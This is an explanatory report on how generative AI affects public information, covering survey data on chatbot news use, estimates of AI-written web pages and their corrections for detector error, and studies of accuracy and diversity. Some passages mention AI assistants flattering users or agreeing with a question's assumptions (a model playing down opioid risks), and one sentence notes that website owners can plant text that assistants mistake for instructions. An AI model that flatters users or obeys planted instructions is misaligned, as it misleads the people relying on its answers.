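# Generative AI and the quality, polarisation and fairness of public information

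## What is the information ecosystem, and how might generative AI harm it?

The information ecosystem is the people, institutions and systems that produce, select, pass on and use public information, and the links between them. It includes newspapers, broadcasters, public agencies, scientists, search engines, social media companies and everyone who reads, watches or shares what they put out. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. To produce text, it uses a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes one word or part of a word at a time.

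Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in 2022, people have used generative AI both to write what they publish and to find information. They put questions to AI assistants (chatbots and the AI summaries that now appear above many search results), which generate an answer where a search engine used to list links. Researchers fear three harms: public information may get worse, people may become more politically divided, and reliable answers may reach some groups and not others.

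### From a reporter to a reader

Suppose a town council votes to close a swimming pool. A reporter attends the meeting, checks the budget with the treasurer and writes an article for the local paper's website. A search engine indexes the article and lists it when a resident searches for information about the pool. She clicks through to read it, and may also see an advertisement or take out a subscription. The revenue helps pay for the reporter to cover the next council meeting.

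An AI assistant changes the middle of this chain. It typically runs the search itself, draws on several pages and writes a short answer, with or without links, so the resident may never open the article. Elsewhere in the chain, the reporter may draft with generative AI, a stranger may use it to fill a copycat site with reworded versions of her article, and a lobbyist may use it to write fifty letters praising the closure. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) include information seekers, content producers, developers of search systems, advertisers and various political actors in the ecosystem. They argue for considering these groups together, because generative AI may change how the groups deal with one another as well as how each of them works.

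Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A resident who mishears the closing date and posts it online spreads misinformation, and so does an AI assistant that gets the date wrong. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive, such as a bribery charge that a campaigner has made up. An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views they already hold. Political scientists also distinguish attitude polarisation, in which opposing groups move towards opposite extremes on an issue, from affective polarisation, in which they come to dislike one another. One can occur without the other. For example, supporters and opponents of the closure may grow more hostile to each other while their opinions about the pool stay the same.

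### The feared harms and where the lists come from

Fears about generative AI's effect on public information are part of a longer effort to catalogue the risks of language models. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces that effort back to a position paper by Bender and colleagues, one of the earliest. It warned about environmental harm, financial costs, the over-representation of dominant viewpoints, hype, and readers finding meaning in synthetic text. Weidinger and colleagues then sorted the risks into six areas, including misinformation. One later review listed five themes and another fourteen categories. Zhou and colleagues object that computer scientists drew up most of these lists from the literature, without consulting the people who provide or seek information in a particular field.

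The researchers recruited ten public health professionals, including nurses and social workers, and ten members of the public who had searched online for information about vaccines, opioid use disorder or intimate partner violence. In 90-minute online sessions, they explained how language models work and showed recorded answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. The participants then brainstormed about what might go wrong. The researchers identified eleven types of risk from the transcripts and notes and grouped them under four headings. The information ecosystem heading covered a decline in the overall quality of information, an erosion of critical thinking, and further inequity in access and literacy.

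The worry about quality had two sources. The first was how easily people could mass-produce misinformation. A vaccine coalition worker imagined someone asking a model for a misleading post and then telling it to "make a hundred of those right now". The second was a private echo chamber, in which an assistant goes along with whatever the user's question assumes. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. A test in the opioid sessions gave this worry some support. When asked about long-term opioid use for chronic pain, a model stressed the benefits and played down the risks. One professional said its tone was perhaps the most positive she had met in any material on the subject. None of the members of the public raised a concern about the answer.

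On critical thinking, participants feared that confident, neatly listed answers give people an illusion of knowing, and that readers lose their usual means of checking who wrote a claim. On inequity, a public health director said she had tried to use a language model to adapt health information for Spanish speakers who read at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old, but could not get messages that would work in practice.

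The study could only produce informed worries, because the researchers asked twenty Americans for negative consequences after showing them models from 2024. It lists ways things might go wrong but doesn't show how often they do. The participants also disagreed. Those with personal experience of the health problems were warmer towards the technology than the professionals were, and more often mentioned how easy access to information could help someone without health insurance.

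Zhou and colleagues put echo chambers under quality, so polarisation has no heading of its own in this list. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) argue that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and easier to aim at particular groups, and that misinformation can contribute to attitude polarisation. Their evidence for the link to polarisation is a 2016 study of what people shared with one another before generative AI was in public use. Whether AI-generated misinformation has the same effect is an empirical question. They also cite an experiment in which conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that AI could also counter misinformation.

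Capraro and colleagues argue that generative AI could both reduce and worsen inequality. Translation, simplified summaries and audio versions can make information accessible to people who were excluded by language or disability. But they expect AI search to narrow the range of sources people see, because a generated answer adds a layer between the user and the websites and usually shows fewer of them than a page of search results. They also worry about quality. A model trained largely on web text gives something like the average answer to a question. If businesses fill the web with such answers to attract search traffic, and new models are trained on that web, the result may be "an average of averages", in which original contributions are hard to find.

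Mitra and colleagues instead use a scheme from Gausen and colleagues that separates consequences (broad changes to the system), mechanisms (the features of the technology that cause those changes) and risks (the harm to society or to particular people). This separation is useful because designers can change a mechanism directly, but not a risk such as harm to democracy.

Content pollution is the mechanism that gets the most attention. When a long article takes days to write, readers can treat its length and polish as some evidence of care. Once anyone can produce such an article with almost no effort, length and polish are no longer evidence of care, even in good articles. Mitra and colleagues describe another mechanism as a "game of telephone". An assistant that condenses several pages may drop a qualification or muddle two facts, and a reader who has not seen the pages is unlikely to notice.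 A third mechanism is the "paradox of reuse", a phrase they take from Taraborelli. Websites supply the material that makes a search engine useful, and search engines have sent them visitors in return. When the search engine shows the answer itself, the visits stop. In the swimming pool example, the resident learns why the pool is closing, but the newspaper that found out earns nothing from her.

They also describe more technical possibilities. A website owner can plant text in a page that an assistant then mistakes for instructions. Search companies may lose the clicks they use to learn which results people find useful. Anyone can run an openly released model without the moderation and record-keeping that a search company applies. In their scheme, all of this leads to risks to democracy, health and wellbeing, and equity between countries. They do not estimate the size of any of these risks.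 They call their treatment "incomplete and speculative" and deny that disruption of the ecosystem is bad in itself.

### Supply, exposure and effect

A claim that generative AI harms public information may be about supply, exposure or effect. Supply is what people and machines produce, exposure is how often people see a given kind of content, and effect is the resulting change in what people believe or do. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

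The supply of false articles can grow without increasing people's exposure to them. Suppose 100 false articles about the swimming pool circulate in the town, and residents open them 10,000 times in total. Someone then uses a language model to add 900 more. If residents spend no more time on false articles than before, and so still open them 10,000 times, supply has grown tenfold but exposure has not changed. Exposure can also grow a great deal while supply barely changes, as when an assistant repeats one wrong answer to every resident who asks. In either case, the effect depends on whether readers believe the story, doubt it, or had already made up their minds about the council.

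Each of the three also needs a comparison with a world without generative AI. A count of AI-written falsehoods includes some that a person would otherwise have written. An assistant that errs one time in ten harms a resident who would otherwise have read the reporter's careful article, but helps one who would otherwise have relied on a neighbour's rumour. The comparison is hard because nobody can observe the world without generative AI. Researchers have to approximate it with data from before 2022 or with an experiment in which only one group uses the technology.

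Content pollution and the paradox of reuse are both claims about supply, although in the paradox of reuse the feared change is a fall in the supply of new reporting. The game of telephone concerns what people see, and weaker critical thinking and polarisation are effects. Arguments about harm often shift from one of these categories to another. Capraro and colleagues, for instance, point to the hundreds of unreliable AI-written news sites and then discuss how misinformation can sway votes and medical choices. They acknowledge that some people ignore misinformation online, but a count of sites does not measure how many people visited them, and without that number the argument lacks a step between supply and effect.

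### How many people now get information through AI

Surveys of chatbot use give a first, rough measure of exposure to generative AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten of all adults used them to search for information. The survey found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year before, though Pew had reworded the question in between. In Britain, 64% of adults and 81% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to figures from the communications regulator Ofcom reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

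The shares are smaller for news, and they depend on how the pollster asks. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports how many people do so "at least sometimes". The Reuters Institute at Oxford counts weekly use in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) covers the past month and defines news broadly enough to include stories people merely come across, a method that Ofcom says raises the figures for every platform. Pew also asked about a single purpose, getting information on the 2026 American elections, in a survey described in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

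| Survey | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Uses chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| Haner | US adults, August 2026 | Gets news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% (9% in 2025) |
| Reuters Institute | Average across many countries, 2026 | Weekly use of chatbots for news | 10% (7% in 2025) |
| Ofcom | UK adults, 2026 | Used AI tools for news in the past month | 21% |
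| Van Green | US adults, 2026 | Used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

Use is rising in most places, but survey results differ for the United States. Pew's figure rose by two-thirds in a year, whereas Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, read the Digital News Report as showing no rise in weekly use in the United States or Britain. The Reuters Institute found growth mainly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe. Pew asked later in the year and used a looser measure than weekly use, and either could explain the difference.

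Hardly anyone uses a chatbot as their main source of news. In the Digital News Report, 1% named AI as their main source, and in Pew's August survey, 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news, while 65% never got news from them. People who do get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely already. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. The most common use was asking a follow-up question, which 42% of chatbot news users reported, and about a third asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. For many users, then, chatbots supplement articles and broadcasts rather than replace them.

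AI search summaries reach far more people, because they appear without anyone looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in Pew's August survey, 77% of US adults said they came across them at least sometimes, and 59% said they did so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Many people also use search to follow the news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. Google shows AI summaries on searches for the background to a story but switches them off for certain news queries, especially about breaking events, so the two figures can't be multiplied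 to estimate how many people see AI summaries of news.

None of these surveys measures what share of all the information people take in has passed through AI, but Ofcom's estimates of time spent on news give an upper limit for news in Britain. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that adults there spend about 72 minutes a day on news. Search engines, news aggregators, social media, video platforms and AI tools together take up 26 of those minutes, so AI tools alone take up less than that. Ofcom also found that just 5% of adults get their news only from such intermediaries. Even if all of them used AI tools, at least three-quarters of the people who get news from AI would still get some from a broadcaster, a newspaper or a publisher's own site.

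## How much of what is published online is now written by AI?

Web pages carry no reliable record of who or what wrote them, so nobody can simply count the AI-generated ones. Researchers instead estimate prevalence, the share of a defined body of content that is AI-generated. They sample pages, run an AI detector on the text of each one, and ideally correct the result for the detector's mistakes. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), researchers warned that today's tools can't give a definitive count. Estimates for 2026 range from a tenth to a half, mainly because researchers sampled different things.

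Most of the samples come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly scans the public web and publishes each scan as an archive. Its crawler can't reach pages behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks it. The estimates therefore provide little information about social media and probably under-represent newspapers with paywalls.

### How a detector's errors change the count

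Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Most of the studies below used detectors of this kind, made by the company Pangram. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because models tend to write more predictably than people do.

Every detector misses some AI-generated text and flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of a sample that it flags therefore mixes correct flags with false ones:

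flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their solution, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives, is to rearrange the equation:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 10% of a sample. The true share is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, the detector catches 82 of the 91 AI-generated pages and wrongly flags 18 of the 909 human ones, so its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the same detector flags only 3% of the sample, the true share is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%, and roughly 20 of its 30 flags are false. False flags distort the result most when AI-generated text is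 rare, and missed pages matter more as it becomes common. The formula fails if a detector flags human and AI-generated text at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. To measure specificity, researchers usually run the detector on text from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag must be a mistake. To measure sensitivity, they need known AI-generated text, which they take from a test collection or generate themselves. Either measurement can mislead. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, a detector that Pangram has released for research. They set it to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The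 false flags clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them.

Sensitivity can also fall sharply when new models come out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that uses Binoculars to find websites made up mostly of AI-generated text. The system caught almost all of the 45 test sites that the researchers generated in April 2025 with the AI tool of Wix, a website-building company. It caught none of the 67 they generated after Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. Pangram's commercial detector did identify the new Wix sites, but the researchers estimated that running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

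### About a quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to deal with these errors. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl scans dated January 2019 to August 2026. Only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) were eligible. They counted a page as AI-written if a language model had generated or edited its text.

A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the web's best-connected sites. The researchers therefore ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. They divided the ranking into six tiers and sampled each separately, including all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier. They then reweighted the results so that each type of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive.

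The researchers ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with some English. They fitted a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for the unknown quantities and narrows them to fit the data. Unlike the formula above, it doesn't need fixed error rates. The model treats whether each page contains AI text as unknown, with a probability that depends on the page's language, its length, the site's tier, the ending of its web address and the date of the scan. The 30 scans from before 2022 show how often each detector flags human pages, and test collections of known AI text help estimate how much it misses. Because the model estimates prevalence and error rates together, the final figure reflects uncertainty about the detectors.

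An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true share was between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval). Growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. The share was higher on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17.0%), and much higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on American government and university sites (about 6%).

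The share of pages containing AI text also varied with a site's position in the web's network of links. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, the share was 11.6%. In the least central tier, which includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, it was 27.5%. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, length and type of web address. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the pages and contributed 79% of the growth since December 2021.

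This affects how much AI text people see, because they don't visit all pages equally often. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Such a person would spend about 30% of their time on the top tier, which has only about 4% of the pages. A rough calculation from the figures for the tiers suggests that they would spend 16% to 21% of their time on pages with AI text. Real readers also arrive through search engines and social media, so this estimate is a poor substitute for data on what people read.

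The 23.6% estimate is less certain than its credible interval suggests. Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in sixteen other ways, and most versions gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. One that kept the detectors' error rates the same before and after 2021 gave 27.7%, but it fitted the data much worse. A bigger problem is that nobody knows which of the later pages were written by AI. If a detector flags more of them, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be making more false flags, for instance because page templates have changed. The main model assumes that the rate of false flags changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let this rate drift from scan to scan. The latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which version was right.

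In practice, the estimate rests mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Binoculars performed close to chance on these pages, and in the most recent scans it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. He and Govindan's test with Wix suggests that this is partly because newer models write text that Binoculars classifies as human-written.

### Why other studies find 10% or 50%

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and the same Open Pangram detector, but found significant signs of AI writing or editing on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is the 32.8% for English-only pages, so the gap between the two studies is larger than the gap between their headline figures.

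Pew Research Center didn't correct for detector error, but that explains little of the gap. The methodology published with its essay shows that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector missed 28% of AI-generated text, as it did on one test collection, correcting for both errors would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

The choice of pages matters more. Pew sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 scans and ran all the text on each page through the detector. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other surrounding material from the rest. They found AI text on 30% of long pages but only 15% of short ones, so leaving out the shortest pages probably raises the share. They estimate that the same detector would flag 13–19% of all English pages if they included the short ones and kept the surrounding text. They say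 this range brackets Pew's result, but the whole range is above 10%. The detector's settings may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of early pages, while theirs flagged 4.5% of early English pages. A stricter setting will also miss more of the lightly edited text.

Pew's 10% covers pages of every age, including many that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages published since its release, the share was 35%, the same as Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites in the Internet Archive. However, only 10–15% of the pages in Pew's sample had a publication date in their code, and these may well differ from the rest of the web, since news sites and blogs have more reason to date their pages than a plumber or a hair salon does.

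The highest of these figures comes from Graphite, a company that helps businesses attract visitors from search engines. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, covers 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The researchers ran three commercial detectors on each article and averaged the results. Broadly, they counted an article as primarily AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of it to AI. The share of such articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and was 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

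Graphite's figure is probably higher than Pew's mainly because of timing and the type of page. Graphite's 50% describes articles from a single quarter, whereas Pew's 35% includes pages from 2023, when fewer people were using AI to write. Graphite also looked only at articles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. Detector error is unlikely to have inflated Graphite's figure much. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and correcting for that barely changes a flagged share of one half. A looser definition can't explain the gap either, since Graphite's rule for counting an article as AI-written is stricter than Pew's.

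| Study | Share of what | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, all languages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages from the same scan | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | AI-generated or substantially AI-edited, uncorrected | 10% |
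| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages from that scan with a date after ChatGPT's launch | AI-generated or substantially AI-edited, uncorrected | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated or AI-assisted, average of three detectors | 50% |

The studies also show different trends. Graphite's share has been level since early 2025, while the share in Visokay and colleagues' data has risen faster than before. Both can be true, because the AI share of the whole web can keep rising while the AI share of new pages stays level. For example, if half of all new pages were AI-generated and new pages replaced a tenth of the web each year, the AI share of the whole web would rise from zero to 5% after one year, 9.5% after two and about 13.6% after three, and would continue rising towards a half.

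In that example each year's rise is smaller than the last, so a level share of new articles doesn't explain why growth across the whole web sped up. AI text may be spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as those of small businesses. Publishers may be adding pages more quickly, or the detector's errors may have changed. Pew's uncorrected figures show a similar pattern. On .com sites, the flagged share rose by less than a percentage point every six months in 2024, but by 2.7 points between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Pew used the same detector, so its figures don't rule out a change in the detector's errors.

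Some evidence for the overall rise doesn't depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted words and punctuation marks characteristic of language models on pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, as did a list of words that included "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". People use these too, and may be picking up habits from AI, so the counts support a rise in AI writing but can't show how large it is.

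### AI-written websites and newspaper articles

He and Govindan asked how many websites consist mostly of AI-generated text. Judging a site as a whole reduces error, because mistakes about single pages tend to average out. They needed a very low rate of false flags because, if 5% of sites were mostly AI-generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human sites, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be human-written. They took 15 pages from each site, removed text repeated from page to page, and trained a simple classifier on the spread of Binoculars scores. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of sites generated by the models of the time.

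The researchers then applied the classifier to 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl. Of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly AI-generated. The share reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for the first half of 2026. The apparent fall may only reflect Binoculars failing to detect text from newer models, and the last figure comes from only 2,839 sites. He and Govindan treat their results as lower bounds.

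Many of these sites seem to exist to make money. About 80% of the mostly AI-generated ones had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of the others. Many belonged to ordinary businesses, including plumbers and clinics, but 18 sites about recipes, homes and lifestyle shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts between them. Each of the 18 credited all its articles to a single invented author. Some owners had taken over abandoned web addresses. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit centre for the study of government and later hosted posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

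AI text is less common in news, where organisations have more to lose from careless automation. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in all. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The web as a whole shows a similar pattern, with less AI text on the best-connected sites.

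The differences by subject and language were larger. AI use was most common in weather reports, which newspapers had often automated before, and was also high in science and health coverage. It was much lower in reports of war and crime. The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, against 8% of those in English. Visokay and colleagues found the reverse for the web. The newspaper researchers suggest that local bilingual outlets rely more on translation and other automation. Machine translation alone probably didn't cause the flags, because when the researchers used a language model to translate 300 English articles, the detector's scores tended to fall.

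In the summer of 2025, an AI-text detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives. The detector rarely flagged regular columnists' work.

Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so outside checks on its detector matter. Of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, the detector flagged five (0.1%) as AI-written. In a test on 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 78% of the articles Pangram had flagged as AI-written and 98% of those it had labelled as human-written. If those rates held for the full sample, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it.

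Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed its use. Whether this matters depends partly on what the AI did, and a "mixed" label doesn't show whether it tidied a sentence or invented a paragraph. There is more reason for concern about fully AI-generated articles. Manual checks found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of 100 such articles, compared with five of 100 human-written ones.

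### How much of it turns up in search results

People who search the web see only a small selection of it, and that selection may contain less AI-generated text than the whole. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers 31,493 search terms in ten categories. In June 2025 the researchers collected the first two pages of Google results for each term and ran a detector on the English-language articles. It labelled 14% of them as AI-generated, and only 7% of those in first place. (Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the share was 18%.)

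Graphite used a single detector for this study, which had wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles in an earlier test. If the same error rate applied here, correcting for it would reduce the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%, which would strengthen Graphite's conclusion. The comparison with new articles, half of which are AI-generated, is a more serious problem. Google returns articles of any age, and many predate ChatGPT, so AI-generated articles would be rarer in its results even if it treated them the same as human-written ones.

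Comparing articles within the same search results avoids some of this difficulty. For search terms that produced both kinds of article, Graphite picked one of each at random and found that the human-written one tended to rank higher. Site reputation could explain the difference, because search engines have long favoured sites that many others link to, and Visokay and colleagues found the least AI text on those sites. The result therefore doesn't show that Google recognises AI-generated text and pushes it down. Graphite also has a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* describes it as a digital marketing agency, and its clients want to know whether cheap AI-generated articles are worth publishing.

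Evidence from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is less reassuring. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched it for the titles of 10,000 how-to guides. In 44% of searches, at least one of the first ten results was from a site made up mostly of AI-generated text. Among the first twenty results, these sites ranked 11.7 on average, barely below other sites at 11.2. Bing may treat AI-generated text differently from Google, or how-to questions may attract more of it. The researchers also classified whole sites, whereas Graphite classified single articles. Neither study recorded which results people clicked on, although Graphite suspects that AI-generated articles get less traffic than human-written ones.

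## Has AI-written text made public information less accurate or less varied?

AI-generated pages might be as accurate and as varied as the ones people would otherwise have written, so more AI text does not necessarily make public information worse. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, compared the AI share of new websites with six signs of quality. As the AI share rose, the sites became more alike in meaning and more cheerful, but there was no significant evidence that they became less accurate.

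### Six fears and six measurements

The researchers drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one from each site, and took the earliest saved copy of each page. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and analysed only that paragraph. They used Pangram's commercial detector to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted.

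The team picked six common fears about AI text from online discussion and turned each into a monthly measure. They then calculated the correlation coefficient between each measure and the AI share. The coefficient is 1 if two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link, and the researchers treated anything below 0.05 as significant. They also asked 853 US adults how much they agreed with a statement of each fear.

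| Fear | Monthly signal | Correlation with AI share | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) | 60.9% |
| More cheerful tone | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) | 72.0% |
| More false information | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 (p = 0.27) | 75.1% |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) | 69.9% |
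| More padding | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) | 60.7% |
| More uniform style | Average overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 (p = 0.17) | 83.0% |

Most respondents believed all six. The most popular belief, that individual writing styles are disappearing, was among the four that the web data did not support. Among people who took a side, 88.3% of the answers from infrequent AI users agreed with the fears, compared with 76.2% from regular users. (The published shares for false information add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the error is in the share who agreed, the true figure is about 65%, still a majority.)

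The survey and the web data conflict less on accuracy than the table suggests. The survey statement, that "I am encountering" false information more frequently, is about what people see, while the fact-check measured the accuracy of randomly chosen new pages. Someone who gets wrong answers from an AI assistant could truthfully agree with the statement even if the average new page were as accurate as ever.

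The researchers measured semantic diversity (how much texts differ in meaning) with a program that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The average similarity was 33% higher between pages with AI text (0.070) than between pages without it (0.053). Both figures are low because two random web pages rarely share a subject.

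The effect on the web as a whole is even smaller. If 35% of new sites contain AI text, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two such sites. If mixed pairs are no more similar than pairs of human-written sites, average similarity rises from 0.0526 to about 0.0547, or by 4%.

The difference in tone was larger, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. Neither difference shows that AI was the cause, because people may use AI most for the kinds of page that were already similar to each other and positive in tone, such as advertisements for services. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive more often on mostly AI-generated sites than on others. The monthly correlations don't show causation either, because the AI share rose throughout most of the period, and anything else that changed steadily over those years would also correlate with it.

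Some evidence on tone avoids this problem. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, had three language models rewrite Danish news articles. The results were modestly more positive than journalists' articles, by 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations. Models do seem to make text somewhat more positive, but much of the gap on the web may come from the kinds of page people use them for.

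### What the accuracy result can rule out

To check accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract up to five checkable claims per page, excluding opinions, predictions and vague statements. Fifty people then searched for evidence on the claims and marked each one as supported, refuted, short of evidence or in dispute. Only refuted claims counted as errors. Each person checked claims from five articles. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* notes that this is roughly 250 pages, a tiny part of the full sample.

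Even if AI pages were twice as error-prone as human-written ones, the study would probably miss it. Its 250 pages are spread over 33 months, which gives seven or eight pages a month, with at most about 38 claims in total. Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written pages are false, and 10% on AI pages. As the AI share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. But with 38 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

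The correlation itself is also uncertain. With 33 independent months, a correlation of −0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.16. The data therefore count against a large rise in refuted claims, but they are compatible with a fall, no change or a modest rise. For style, the correlation of 0.24 has an interval from about −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 found for meaning. Finding "no significant evidence" of a uniform style therefore does not show that styles are as varied as before.

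Using one paragraph per page also misses some of the problems people fear. A page that makes the same point in six paragraphs looks no more padded than one that makes it once. According to The Decoder, Dolezal said AI could still be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims", which his team did not count.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for much of what such a fact-check leaves out. They define it as text that a model generates in response to a factual question, that a reader would reasonably take as authoritative, and that has at least one of several faults. It may contain an error, rely on a single school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, lack references, or cite sources that do not exist or do not support it. A factually accurate answer can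 still be careless speech, for example if an assistant tells a resident that the swimming pool is closing because of its repair bill but doesn't mention that the council's own surveyor disputes the bill.

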